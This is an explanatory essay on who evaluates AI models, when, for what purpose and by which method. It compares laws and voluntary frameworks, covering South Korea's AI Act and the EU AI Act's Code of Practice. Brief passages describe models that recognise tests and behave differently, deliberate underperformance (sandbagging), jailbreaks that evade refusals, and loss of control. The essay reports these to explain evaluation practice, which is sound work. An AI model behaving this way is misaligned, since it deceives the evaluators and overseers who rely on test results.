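# Who evaluates AI models, when, for what purpose and by which method: how rules settle it or leave it open

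## What a model evaluation is, and what a rule about it has to settle

A model evaluation is a structured test or study of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, what it tends to do, or what its makers can prevent it from doing. The model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It takes in a question or instruction and produces text, code or images. Users usually interact with a system, which combines the model with a chat window, filters that block certain requests and answers, and perhaps tools such as a search engine. Evaluators can test the model alone or the whole system, and the results can be quite different.

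Developers need such tests because they cannot infer a large model's abilities from its design. They train it on a huge amount of text and find out afterwards what it has learned. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based on interviews with 16 experts, contrasts these models with aerospace and medicine, where strong theory supports drawing general conclusions from safety tests. Nobody has such a theory for AI models yet, so developers have to rely more on testing. If a model is good at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If it lies, or does things that nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR.

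### The main kinds of evaluation

Some names for evaluations describe a method and others describe what the evaluator wants to learn, which is one reason lists of evaluations look untidy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its main appeal is that every model gets the same tasks, so scores can be compared across models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a benchmark becomes less useful over time. Test questions leak into developers' training data, which inflates scores, and once most models score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

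In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system plays the adversary and looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, changing tactics as it learns how the model reacts. Because it doesn't work from a fixed list, a red team can find failures that no benchmark author thought of. But the results depend heavily on the set-up, which Bengio and colleagues note includes who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. A red team may therefore find nothing because it had too little time.

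An uplift study compares what people achieve with a model to what they achieve without it, usually with ordinary internet access as the baseline. It goes further than most red-teaming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a red-team exercise tends to end as soon as the model produces harmful content. This leaves it unknown whether anyone could use that content, and whether a web search would have served them just as well.

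The other names describe what is being tested. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when pushed. Evaluators put much of their effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing power to bring out the model's full ability. If elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect the tester's effort more than the model's limits. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it misleads a user to finish a task that it could finish honestly. Pushing the model hard would spoil this kind of test, because the evaluator wants to see its ordinary behaviour. Ordinary behaviour is getting harder to observe, since models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protective measures around a model work. For instance, the tester may try to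 get past the model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to evade its restrictions.

Evaluators can combine methods and aims freely. To learn whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, which is a capability question, an evaluator might test it on a biology benchmark, hire specialists to red-team it, or run an uplift study with volunteers. The three methods might give different answers.

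### Risk assessment, audit and certification

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a benchmark result measures neither. A risk assessor has to add other facts, such as who will use the model, what attackers want and which safeguards stand in their way, and then compare the estimated risk with a level that someone has decided to accept. Bengio and colleagues list model evaluation as one of fourteen practices for analysing risk, alongside impact assessments, field tests and audits. The list also includes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evaluation results often supply part of that evidence.

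An audit is a formal check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. An auditor may run model evaluations or rely on existing ones, but the job is wider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Its auditors would do both, and would examine the company's records and activities as well as its technology. The practical difference between an audit and an evaluation is that only the audit requires a standard to check against.

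Conformity assessment, which is closely related to evaluation, checks whether a system meets certain standards. Certification adds a formal attestation that outsiders can rely on, and its value depends on who wrote the criteria. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the American trade union federation, complained to a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, that certifications generally establish only that a developer followed a promised set of guidelines, and that the developer or its industry has typically written them.

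Writers use "evaluation" and related terms much more loosely than these distinctions suggest. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) treats audits, risk assessments and pre-release certifications as types of evaluation. Two of the experts who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute described evaluation as part of auditing, while two others described auditing as part of evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "evaluation" for the underlying test and "audit" for the formal process an organisation builds around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for those that also cover the process behind it.

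The wording matters outside academic papers. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, so a company could honour the pledge either by hiring a firm to check its paperwork or by hiring a laboratory to attack its model.

### Where a rule about evaluation can stand

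Legislatures write some of the rules about evaluation, and many other bodies write the rest. A statute binds everyone within its scope and can be enforced through penalties or courts, but it is slow to amend, so legislatures tend to write it in general terms. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties, including evaluation, on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable general models.

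A code of practice describes how a developer can meet such a duty. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. A technical standard is more detailed and sets out a procedure or minimum conditions that anyone can adopt. Lawyers call codes, guidance and standards soft law, meaning texts that shape conduct without legally binding everyone.

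Companies also set their own rules. Since 2023, several leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out what they will test for and which results will make them act. These frameworks usually contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must do something. For instance, the company promises tighter security and closer monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon.

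The lowest level of rule is the contract or informal agreement between a developer and an evaluator, which sets the dates, the access, the fee and what the evaluator may publish. Hardly anyone outside the two organisations sees these terms, yet they can determine how useful a test is. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and later reported that it had received four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

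These layers influence each other. Staufer and colleagues observe that soft law often supplies the detail that high-level requirements lack. Soft law can also come first, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that early habits around access, evaluation and disclosure shape what a later law can realistically require. A contract term that evaluators accept today for lack of bargaining power may therefore look like normal practice by the time a legislature considers the subject.

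### Four questions, and two that follow from them

A developer cannot know what a rule at any layer requires until someone has settled when the assessment takes place, who does it, for what purpose and how. Staufer and colleagues identified these four points and found that governance texts consistently require an assessment but often leave the points open.

A model can be evaluated by its own developer, which is called self-assessment, or by a third-party evaluator, which is any evaluator outside the developer, whether hired, self-funded or official. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a period, with access to internal material and staff, and so falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

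The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes tests done before training, during training, before deployment and after deployment. "Before deployment" is ambiguous because developers also deploy models inside their own companies, sometimes before a public release and sometimes without one. A rule that mentions only release does not cover this internal deployment.

"For what" covers the property under test and the decision the result is meant to inform. A company that wants to rank its model against competitors needs a different test from one that wants to know whether its model would be dangerous to release. "How" covers the method, the amount of elicitation and the exact version of the model. The version matters because small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may undo its built-in safety features.

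A rule also has to settle what access the evaluator gets. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. It also matters whether the evaluator can switch off the safeguards, and how much time and computing power it has.

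The other question is what consequence a result has. The developer might have to publish a report, add safeguards or hold back a release, or nobody might have to do anything. People who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations do not always change what companies do or release. The answers to all six questions, together with the practices that have grown up around them, make up an evaluation regime.

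### Two developers under one law

Imagine a law whose only provision on the subject reads: "The developer shall evaluate the model." Two invented companies set out to comply.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| By whom | Its own staff | An outside team that it pays |
| When | A month after public release | Two months before release |
| For what | To rank the model against competitors | To learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon |
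| How | A public benchmark of general knowledge | An uplift study with novices |
| Access | The finished product, filters on | The model with its filters off |
| Result | 91 per cent of answers correct | Novices with the model planned slightly better than novices with only the internet |

Both have obeyed the law, but an official who receives the two results cannot use them to tell which model is safer.

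Most of the trouble arises because the law doesn't say what the evaluation is for. A's figure describes general knowledge and B's describes a hazard, and neither can be converted into the other. If the law had required a test of weapons-related ability, A's benchmark would not have counted.

Fixing that alone would not make the results comparable, because the law also doesn't specify a method. A could switch to a multiple-choice chemistry test and report the share of correct answers, while B kept reporting a difference between two groups of people. A model might do well on the chemistry questions and still give a novice hardly any practical help.

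The missing date affects how useful each result is. A's result arrives when the public already has the model, so it cannot inform the decision to release. B's arrives in time, but it concerns an earlier version, and if B trains the model further in the remaining two months, the finding may no longer hold for the released product. A legislator who wants a result that is both early enough to act on and true of the final product has to require two tests, or a new test after any substantial change.

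Because the law does not specify an evaluator, the official cannot tell how far to trust either company. A tested its own model and chose the benchmark, and it may well have picked one on which it expected to score well. B's team is more independent and probably has more expertise, though it may hope for another contract. The evaluator's access to the model also affects what a result shows. Suppose A did test for dangerous knowledge, with the filters on, and found none. That test cannot show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filters hid it.

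The law also sets no consequence for an evaluation's result. If B's study had found a large uplift, B could have released the model the next morning and still complied with the law.

There is a decent argument for a statute to leave the evaluation method to a code or standard that experts can revise each year. A law that named a particular benchmark would go out of date once models reached the top of the scale, and until then developers would have a strong incentive to train for the test. The argument is much weaker for leaving open whether an outsider must do the testing, whether it must happen before release, and what a developer must do after a bad result, because those choices don't go out of date when the next model comes out.

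## What laws and voluntary frameworks require, and what they leave open

Two surveys give some idea of how often rules leave these choices open. One covers 21 governance frameworks, from the EU's AI Act to individual developers' policies, and the other covers laws, guidance and strategies in 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Both found many rules that call for evaluation but few that describe it in any detail. The counts need careful reading because neither survey measured exactly what its summary suggests.

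### What 21 frameworks ask evaluators to report

Staufer and colleagues picked frameworks that they considered influential for the evaluation of the most advanced models. They classed six as regulations and six as company policies. The other nine are a mixture of summit declarations, official guidance and expert documents. They then gave each framework a 1 or a 0 on nine points. Three of the points are general principles: whether an evaluation report should justify its choices, state its assumptions and admit its limitations. The other six concern particular facts about the evaluation. Adding up the scores for those six by type of document gives these totals:

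| What the framework wants reported | Regulations (of 6) | Other norms (of 9) | Company policies (of 6) | All (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who: the evaluators' expertise and background | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| What: the scope, aim and type of evaluation | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| How: the procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Access: access to the model, plus time, money and computing power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
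| Integrity: the selection and payment of evaluators | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Review: independent checks and ways to correct errors | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

Access is the weakest row. Only the EU's rules and the international scientific report on AI safety score a 1 there, and no company policy does.

Staufer and colleagues scored regulations and company policies by different tests, so the table is not good evidence that companies regulate themselves more thoroughly than governments regulate them. A regulation scored if it required or recommended that someone report a feature, whereas a company policy scored if it disclosed the feature itself. Five of the six company policies score on "who" and all six on "how", while only one of the six regulations scores on either. The high company score on "how" is unsurprising, because a company that describes its own testing procedure will almost always disclose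 something about how it tests.

The regulations in the table also differ in legal status. Brazil's entry was a bill, Singapore's was optional guidance, and the American entry was an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force. South Korea's law had passed but not yet taken effect. The EU is the only entry with a full set of marks, but Staufer and colleagues scored its AI Act together with a draft of the voluntary code of practice. The table therefore has no clear example of a binding law that by itself requires anyone to report who evaluated a model or how.

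A more serious problem is that the scores measure reporting requirements. A framework can require a report on who the evaluator was and still let the developer choose anyone. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gets a 1 for "who", although it accepts internal experts as well as independent assessors. Conversely, Biden's order gets a 0 for "how", although it told developers of the most powerful models to report the results of red-team tests, which at least partly answers the question of method.

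Staufer and colleagues' table of frameworks has no column for timing, although they say "when" is one of four points that frameworks often leave open. They touch on timing only by asking, under "what", whether anyone will repeat the evaluation, and by including the evaluators' time under "access". Four of the ten experts they interviewed indicated that evaluators would welcome guidance on timeframes. This is decent evidence that timing is unsettled in practice, but it does not show how many frameworks leave it open.

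All four points may well be right, but the scores mostly show that governance texts seldom call for the information a reader needs to interpret an evaluation. Finding out what the texts prescribe requires looking at the individual duties.

### What 136 provisions require

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) study "middle powers", which they define as places that host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. Their sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and leaves out the United States and China. Between June and July 2026, they went through official texts and made one entry for each section that dealt with evaluation or verification. They found 136 such provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions.

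The survey counted a provision only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what that actor should measure. A bare duty to hold an annual audit would not qualify. Because the survey excludes some of the vaguest rules, its figures, if anything, make evaluation duties look more specific than they are.

Ninety of the 136 provisions allow organisations to assess themselves, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either, so fewer than thirty require an independent assessor. Provisions for independent assessment often come from older kinds of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, expects financial firms to have qualified external parties review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, as part of the ordinary supervision of banks' suppliers.

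Forty-three provisions address deployers, the organisations that use AI, and forty address providers, who supply it, so the duties don't fall mainly on the companies that build models. A bank that deploys a chatbot is well placed to find out whether the chatbot gives customers bad advice about mortgages. But the bank usually can't switch off the developer's filters to see what the underlying model would do, and it has little reason to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

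Many rules don't make clear whether they cover a model or the product built around it. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or similar concepts, and only half describe a model. Others use "system" but list properties of a model, or refer only to "AI" or "technology". Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU distinguishes models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer and its customer could each think the same rule applies to the other.

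The provisions name sixteen mechanisms, including red-teaming, audits and certification. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions. Schwab and colleagues report that in the great majority of cases the text names a mechanism without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a condition for failure, but they don't give a figure. If they are right, most of these tests have no pass mark, so a developer can fall short only by not running them. Uplift studies appear only twice in the sample, in the EU's code of practice and in the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own methods.

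Only six of the 136 provisions, about 4 per cent, are legally binding. Among all the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, which also cover risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting, the share is 22 per cent. Two of the six binding provisions do not require anyone to run a test. A third makes the European Commission responsible for assessing certain systems itself, and a fourth requires Brazilian courts to have the impact assessments of their own AI audited. Only the remaining two, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to model developers.

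What would happen after a bad result is also unclear. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, such as a safety institute, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Fewer than a quarter of the related rules on risk assessment require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, so an organisation could find and record a serious problem without having a duty to tell anyone outside.

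The proportions shouldn't be taken too literally. Each section counts once, so a long piece of guidance contributes more entries than a short statute, and New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. Schwab and colleagues also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU looks the most complete. These problems affect the small number of binding duties much less, because that count depends on a handful of laws that anyone can check, though one of them does need checking.

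### Does Korean law make developers evaluate their models?

The abstract of Schwab and colleagues' paper states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the findings count Korea's Article 30 as such a duty. This contradiction is important because Korea would be the only example outside the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, it applies to businesses that develop and provide AI, so a model developer can fall within its scope. The remaining question is whether Article 30 requires that developer to do anything.

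The article titles in Korea's AI law suggest fairly strongly that certification is voluntary. In the English contents list attributed to Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the titles of the next two articles, on transparency and safety, both begin with "Obligation". Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a legal guide, also describes certification as voluntary for businesses and as something the minister may support.

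The Korean Act has a stronger clause for "high-impact" AI. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, quotes it as a duty to "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", which requires an attempt but not certification itself. The paper places these words in Article 31, but that article is about transparency, so the reference is probably a slip for Article 30. According to the paper, the Act requires no third-party conformity assessment, and users should give priority to certified systems but don't have to choose them.

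ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that favours lighter regulation, describes Article 30 as support for voluntary certification and then notes an "obligation" for high-impact AI. These descriptions seem to conflict, but a legal duty to make an effort fits both, which probably explains why the summary uses them.

The clause is narrow as well as soft, because "high-impact" depends mainly on the area of use, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The listed areas include drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. A general-purpose model, however capable, qualifies only if it is part of a system used in one of these areas.

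Failing to obtain a certificate doesn't lead directly to a fine either. ITIF lists three breaches that do: not telling users they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, not appointing a domestic representative when a foreign firm needs one, and ignoring a corrective order. The ministry might conceivably order a company to try harder and then fine it for refusing, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 21,500 euros according to Lee-Makiyama and his co-authors.

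Schwab and colleagues' abstract therefore looks right, but their count looks too generous. There is some basis for counting Article 30, since it is in a statute and addresses businesses. However, nobody on the team could read Korean at a high level, so they relied on AI-assisted translation with further checks, which they concede cannot remove every coding error. Without Article 30, only one of the 136 provisions, Article 55 of the EU Act, is a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model.

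Korea binds developers differently. Under Article 32, companies whose systems exceed a threshold of training computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and submit the results to the ministry. A developer would struggle to do this properly without testing its model, but the duty is to assess risk, and a company could try to meet it with a desk study.

The rest of the Korean regime leaves open who evaluates and when, sometimes deliberately. Article 35 calls on operators of high-impact AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and the 2025 draft of the implementing decree allowed them to do so in-house or through a third party. ITIF also complained that the rules didn't settle whether businesses had to check their systems only before first deployment or again after a significant update.

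### Five texts and four questions

Neither survey covers the newest American rules, although many of the leading developers are American. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States, and Staufer and colleagues finished before California and New York had passed their laws. This section therefore applies the previous section's four questions directly to a few influential texts.

The NIST framework is a voluntary guide from 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Sixteen companies initially made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 is a Californian statute, in force since January 2026, for developers of "frontier models". Schwab and colleagues describe these as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computational operations. The statute's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE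 Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows the Californian law. The White House Accord is the September 2026 pledge mentioned in the previous section.

| Text | Force | By whom | When | For what | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Internal experts outside the front-line development team, independent assessors, or both | Before deployment and regularly in operation | To judge whether a system is trustworthy, which includes safety, security and fairness | The user selects and documents the measures |
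| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | The company, which also considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | To judge whether severe risks would exceed the company's own thresholds | Each company decides |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | In time to inform deployment, with a published summary by release | To assess catastrophic risk | The developer decides and publishes its approach |
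| RAISE Act (New York) | Law from 2027 | The developer, with disclosure of outside involvement | By release | To assess the risk of catastrophic harm | The developer decides and publishes its approach |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | Open in the reported terms | Open in the reported terms | Open in the reported terms |

These texts are clearest about the purpose of evaluation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction or evades its developer's control. A developer couldn't plausibly assess that risk with a benchmark of general knowledge. The Seoul commitments go further by linking the assessment to a decision, since the companies promised not to develop or deploy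 a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no regulator enforces the promise.

The NIST framework has a much broader purpose, which suits a guide for every kind of AI but makes it less useful for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous. Schwab and colleagues point out that NIST borrows a standard definition of safety, under which a system must not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Someone still has to define those conditions, and the framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

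The legally binding texts demand less than the voluntary ones on who evaluates a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in its assessments. A developer could probably comply by reporting that none were. The law may be meant to work largely through the embarrassment such a report might cause, but a duty to disclose is still weaker than a duty to bring in an outside evaluator. The White House Accord commits its signatories to using one, but nobody can take them to court if they don't.

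All the texts except the accord expect some assessment by the time of deployment. California's SB 53 also partly covers internal deployment. A large developer must explain how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither SB 53 nor the two older voluntary texts guarantee evaluators a minimum number of days or require the tested version to be identical to the one the public receives, although SB 53 does call for a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model.

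None of the five prescribes a particular test. This is the easiest omission to defend, for the reasons given earlier, and California has a partial substitute. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own approach. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so the state in effect enforces the method each company chose.

A developer takes on much more legal risk by committing to an uplift study with a stated threshold than by committing to "appropriate testing", because the precise commitment is easier to break and gives the attorney general something definite to check. Unless regulators or competitors push for precision, a cautious company lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording.

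## How the European Union turns a short legal duty into a procedure

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* is the one clear example in the survey of twenty jurisdictions of a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. It covers evaluation in a single clause. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

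The clause is clearest about the evaluation's purpose. The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On method, the clause requires adversarial testing but otherwise refers to protocols and tools without naming any. It makes the provider responsible for the evaluation and doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a provider could reasonably conclude that its own staff may do all the testing.

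The clause doesn't give a date either. Another part of Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This implies that providers should start assessing risks before release, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce a requirement that is only implied.

### The Code of Practice

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the code for general-purpose models supplies most of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code together with stakeholders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the experts had invited further comments through a survey and workshops for providers.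 The companies subject to the duty therefore had some influence over the Code's interpretation of it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) expands Article 55 into ten commitments over 40 pages. A company that signs must write a safety framework, identify each model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must reduce any unacceptable risks and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Model evaluation is one step in the risk analysis.

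Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes.

### When a developer has to evaluate

The Code requires two levels of testing. Evaluations in a full risk assessment must meet the detailed conditions in Appendix 3, while lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, do not have to.

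| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point in the developer's framework | A lighter evaluation | At the trigger point |
| Release on the EU market | A full assessment and a report | Before release, with some leeway for the report |
| A deliberate change that undermines the earlier safety case and will reach the market | A full assessment and an updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
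| Other grounds to doubt the earlier safety case, such as a serious incident or a much better test method | A full assessment and an updated report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months since the last report on one of the developer's most capable models | A full assessment and an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

Developers set their own trigger points and have to justify them. These points can be defined by the calendar, the computing power used for training or the number of people with access to the model, among other things. The Code doesn't set a maximum interval between lighter evaluations.

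The developer can reuse earlier work in a full assessment if that work is still appropriate. The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model hasn't changed, if the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe", a category that also matters for outside testing.

The Code is weaker on internal deployment. If a developer uses a new model only inside the company for several months, it must run lighter evaluations during that time, but it needs a full assessment only if those evaluations or other monitoring show a need for one. Signatories promise not to develop or use a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, and the definition of "use" includes internal use. However, they may have to base that judgement on automated tests alone.

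### How good the evaluation has to be

The Code mostly lets developers choose their methods. It gives benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as examples, but doesn't match any of them to a particular risk. It does require some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Developers must also test their safeguards under attack, and the more their case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be.

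Appendix 3 sets three conditions for scientific quality. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. A developer can support this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions weren't in the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers could obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

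The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's risk scenario. If the scenario includes criminals who could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, the evaluators must be able to do so too. They must also give the model the tools it would probably have in real products, and try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming during the test (sandbagging).

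This makes it much harder for a developer to comply by running a low-effort test, but the developer still writes the scenario that determines how much elicitation is required. A scenario with a lone amateur requires far less than one with a well-funded criminal group. The AI Office can at least look for this problem, because the developer must report how it elicited the model and what its risk modelling found.

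Many of these requirements use the phrase "state of the art". The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which means what the providers of these models accept as best, so companies can't lower the standard just by agreeing on an easy test. But two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a given cyber test is at the forefront, and the chapter has no procedure for settling the disagreement. A taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs, may help because its job is to encourage consistent application of the Code.

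### Staff, time and access

An evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is evaluating. The Code suggests three ways to show such expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published test method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of work in a relevant field. These are only indications, so a skilled hacker without a degree could qualify.

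The team needs enough time to design the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code (Samwald et al.) gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but does not set this as a minimum. This is the Code's most useful number for evaluators because they can cite it when they negotiate with a developer.

SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, a fifth of the Code's figure. OpenAI has signed the Code, but the shorter period doesn't prove a breach. The Code allows the period to vary with the risk and the novelty of the method, so a team that reuses its own tests might need less time. OpenAI may also have relied on other evaluators to meet its commitment. The case suggests that the Code's figure is not yet normal practice, even among signatories.

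Evaluators must also have "adequate" access, computing power, staff and engineering support. Depending on the test, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives no figures for computing power or money. According to the Code, engineering support matters because software bugs and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

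### The duty to bring in outsiders

The Code goes furthest beyond the wording of Article 55 on who evaluates. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources on the same terms as the internal team, apart from some security precautions. They may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the external tests without permission.

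An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and must be free from the developer's control when drawing conclusions. A fee for a single job probably doesn't create financial dependence, but a laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer would be harder to defend as independent. The Code doesn't specify what share of income would be too much. Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office.

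There are two exemptions, one for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier model and one for developers that fail to appoint a qualified evaluator.

#### The exemption for similar models

A developer can skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full assessment, and in the second case the AI Office must already have the report. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have access to its parameters, so it can't use a competitor's closed model that it knows only from the outside.

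The comparison has three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor improvement that adds no material risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, that indicates a material increase in risk.

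This exemption is fairly narrow for a new flagship model. Developers usually release such models because they are more capable, and a large improvement in hacking ability should show up in a cyber benchmark. The exemption fits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models much better. Exempting them makes sense because qualified evaluators could then spend their time on models that pose new risks.

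It could still be wider in practice than it looks. The developer runs the benchmarks itself, and two models may both answer 98 per cent of the questions correctly even though one is much better at real attacks. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

Small improvements could also add up. Suppose model A scores 60 on a cyber benchmark and passes a full assessment. Model B scores 61, and the developer treats the difference as minor and skips the external evaluation. Once the rest of B's assessment is complete and the AI Office has the report, B can become the reference for model C, which scores 62. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to compare C with A. A developer that releases frequent small updates might therefore release models increasingly more capable than A without an external evaluation. It would have to justify each step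 to the AI Office and include a safety margin for uncertainty, so an attentive official could stop the process.

If a model counts as similarly safe for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and need not publish a summary of its report. A mistaken classification would therefore remove several of the ways outsiders might discover the mistake.

#### The exemption for a failed search

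A developer may also proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint a qualified one despite searching early and promptly notifying any evaluators it has identified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. Without outside evaluation, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to postpone the release.

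This exemption is looser because it applies when the developer fails to appoint someone, even if there is no real shortage of evaluators. The Code doesn't require the developer to offer a reasonable fee or terms, so a developer could publish an unattractive offer, receive no suitable applications and claim the exemption. It could also reject an evaluator that refuses its confidentiality terms, since an evaluator that needs confidential commercial information counts as qualified only if it has agreed to protect that information.

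Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, because without one a lack of specialists in a new field could block every release, or a few evaluators could demand almost any price. A leading developer would find the exemption hard to use in biology, where it could hardly claim not to know of organisations such as SecureBio. It could use the exemption more plausibly for harmful manipulation or loss of control, where it might argue that few teams have enough experience. A requirement to publish the terms of the offer would make abuse easier to detect.

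#### Outside testing after release

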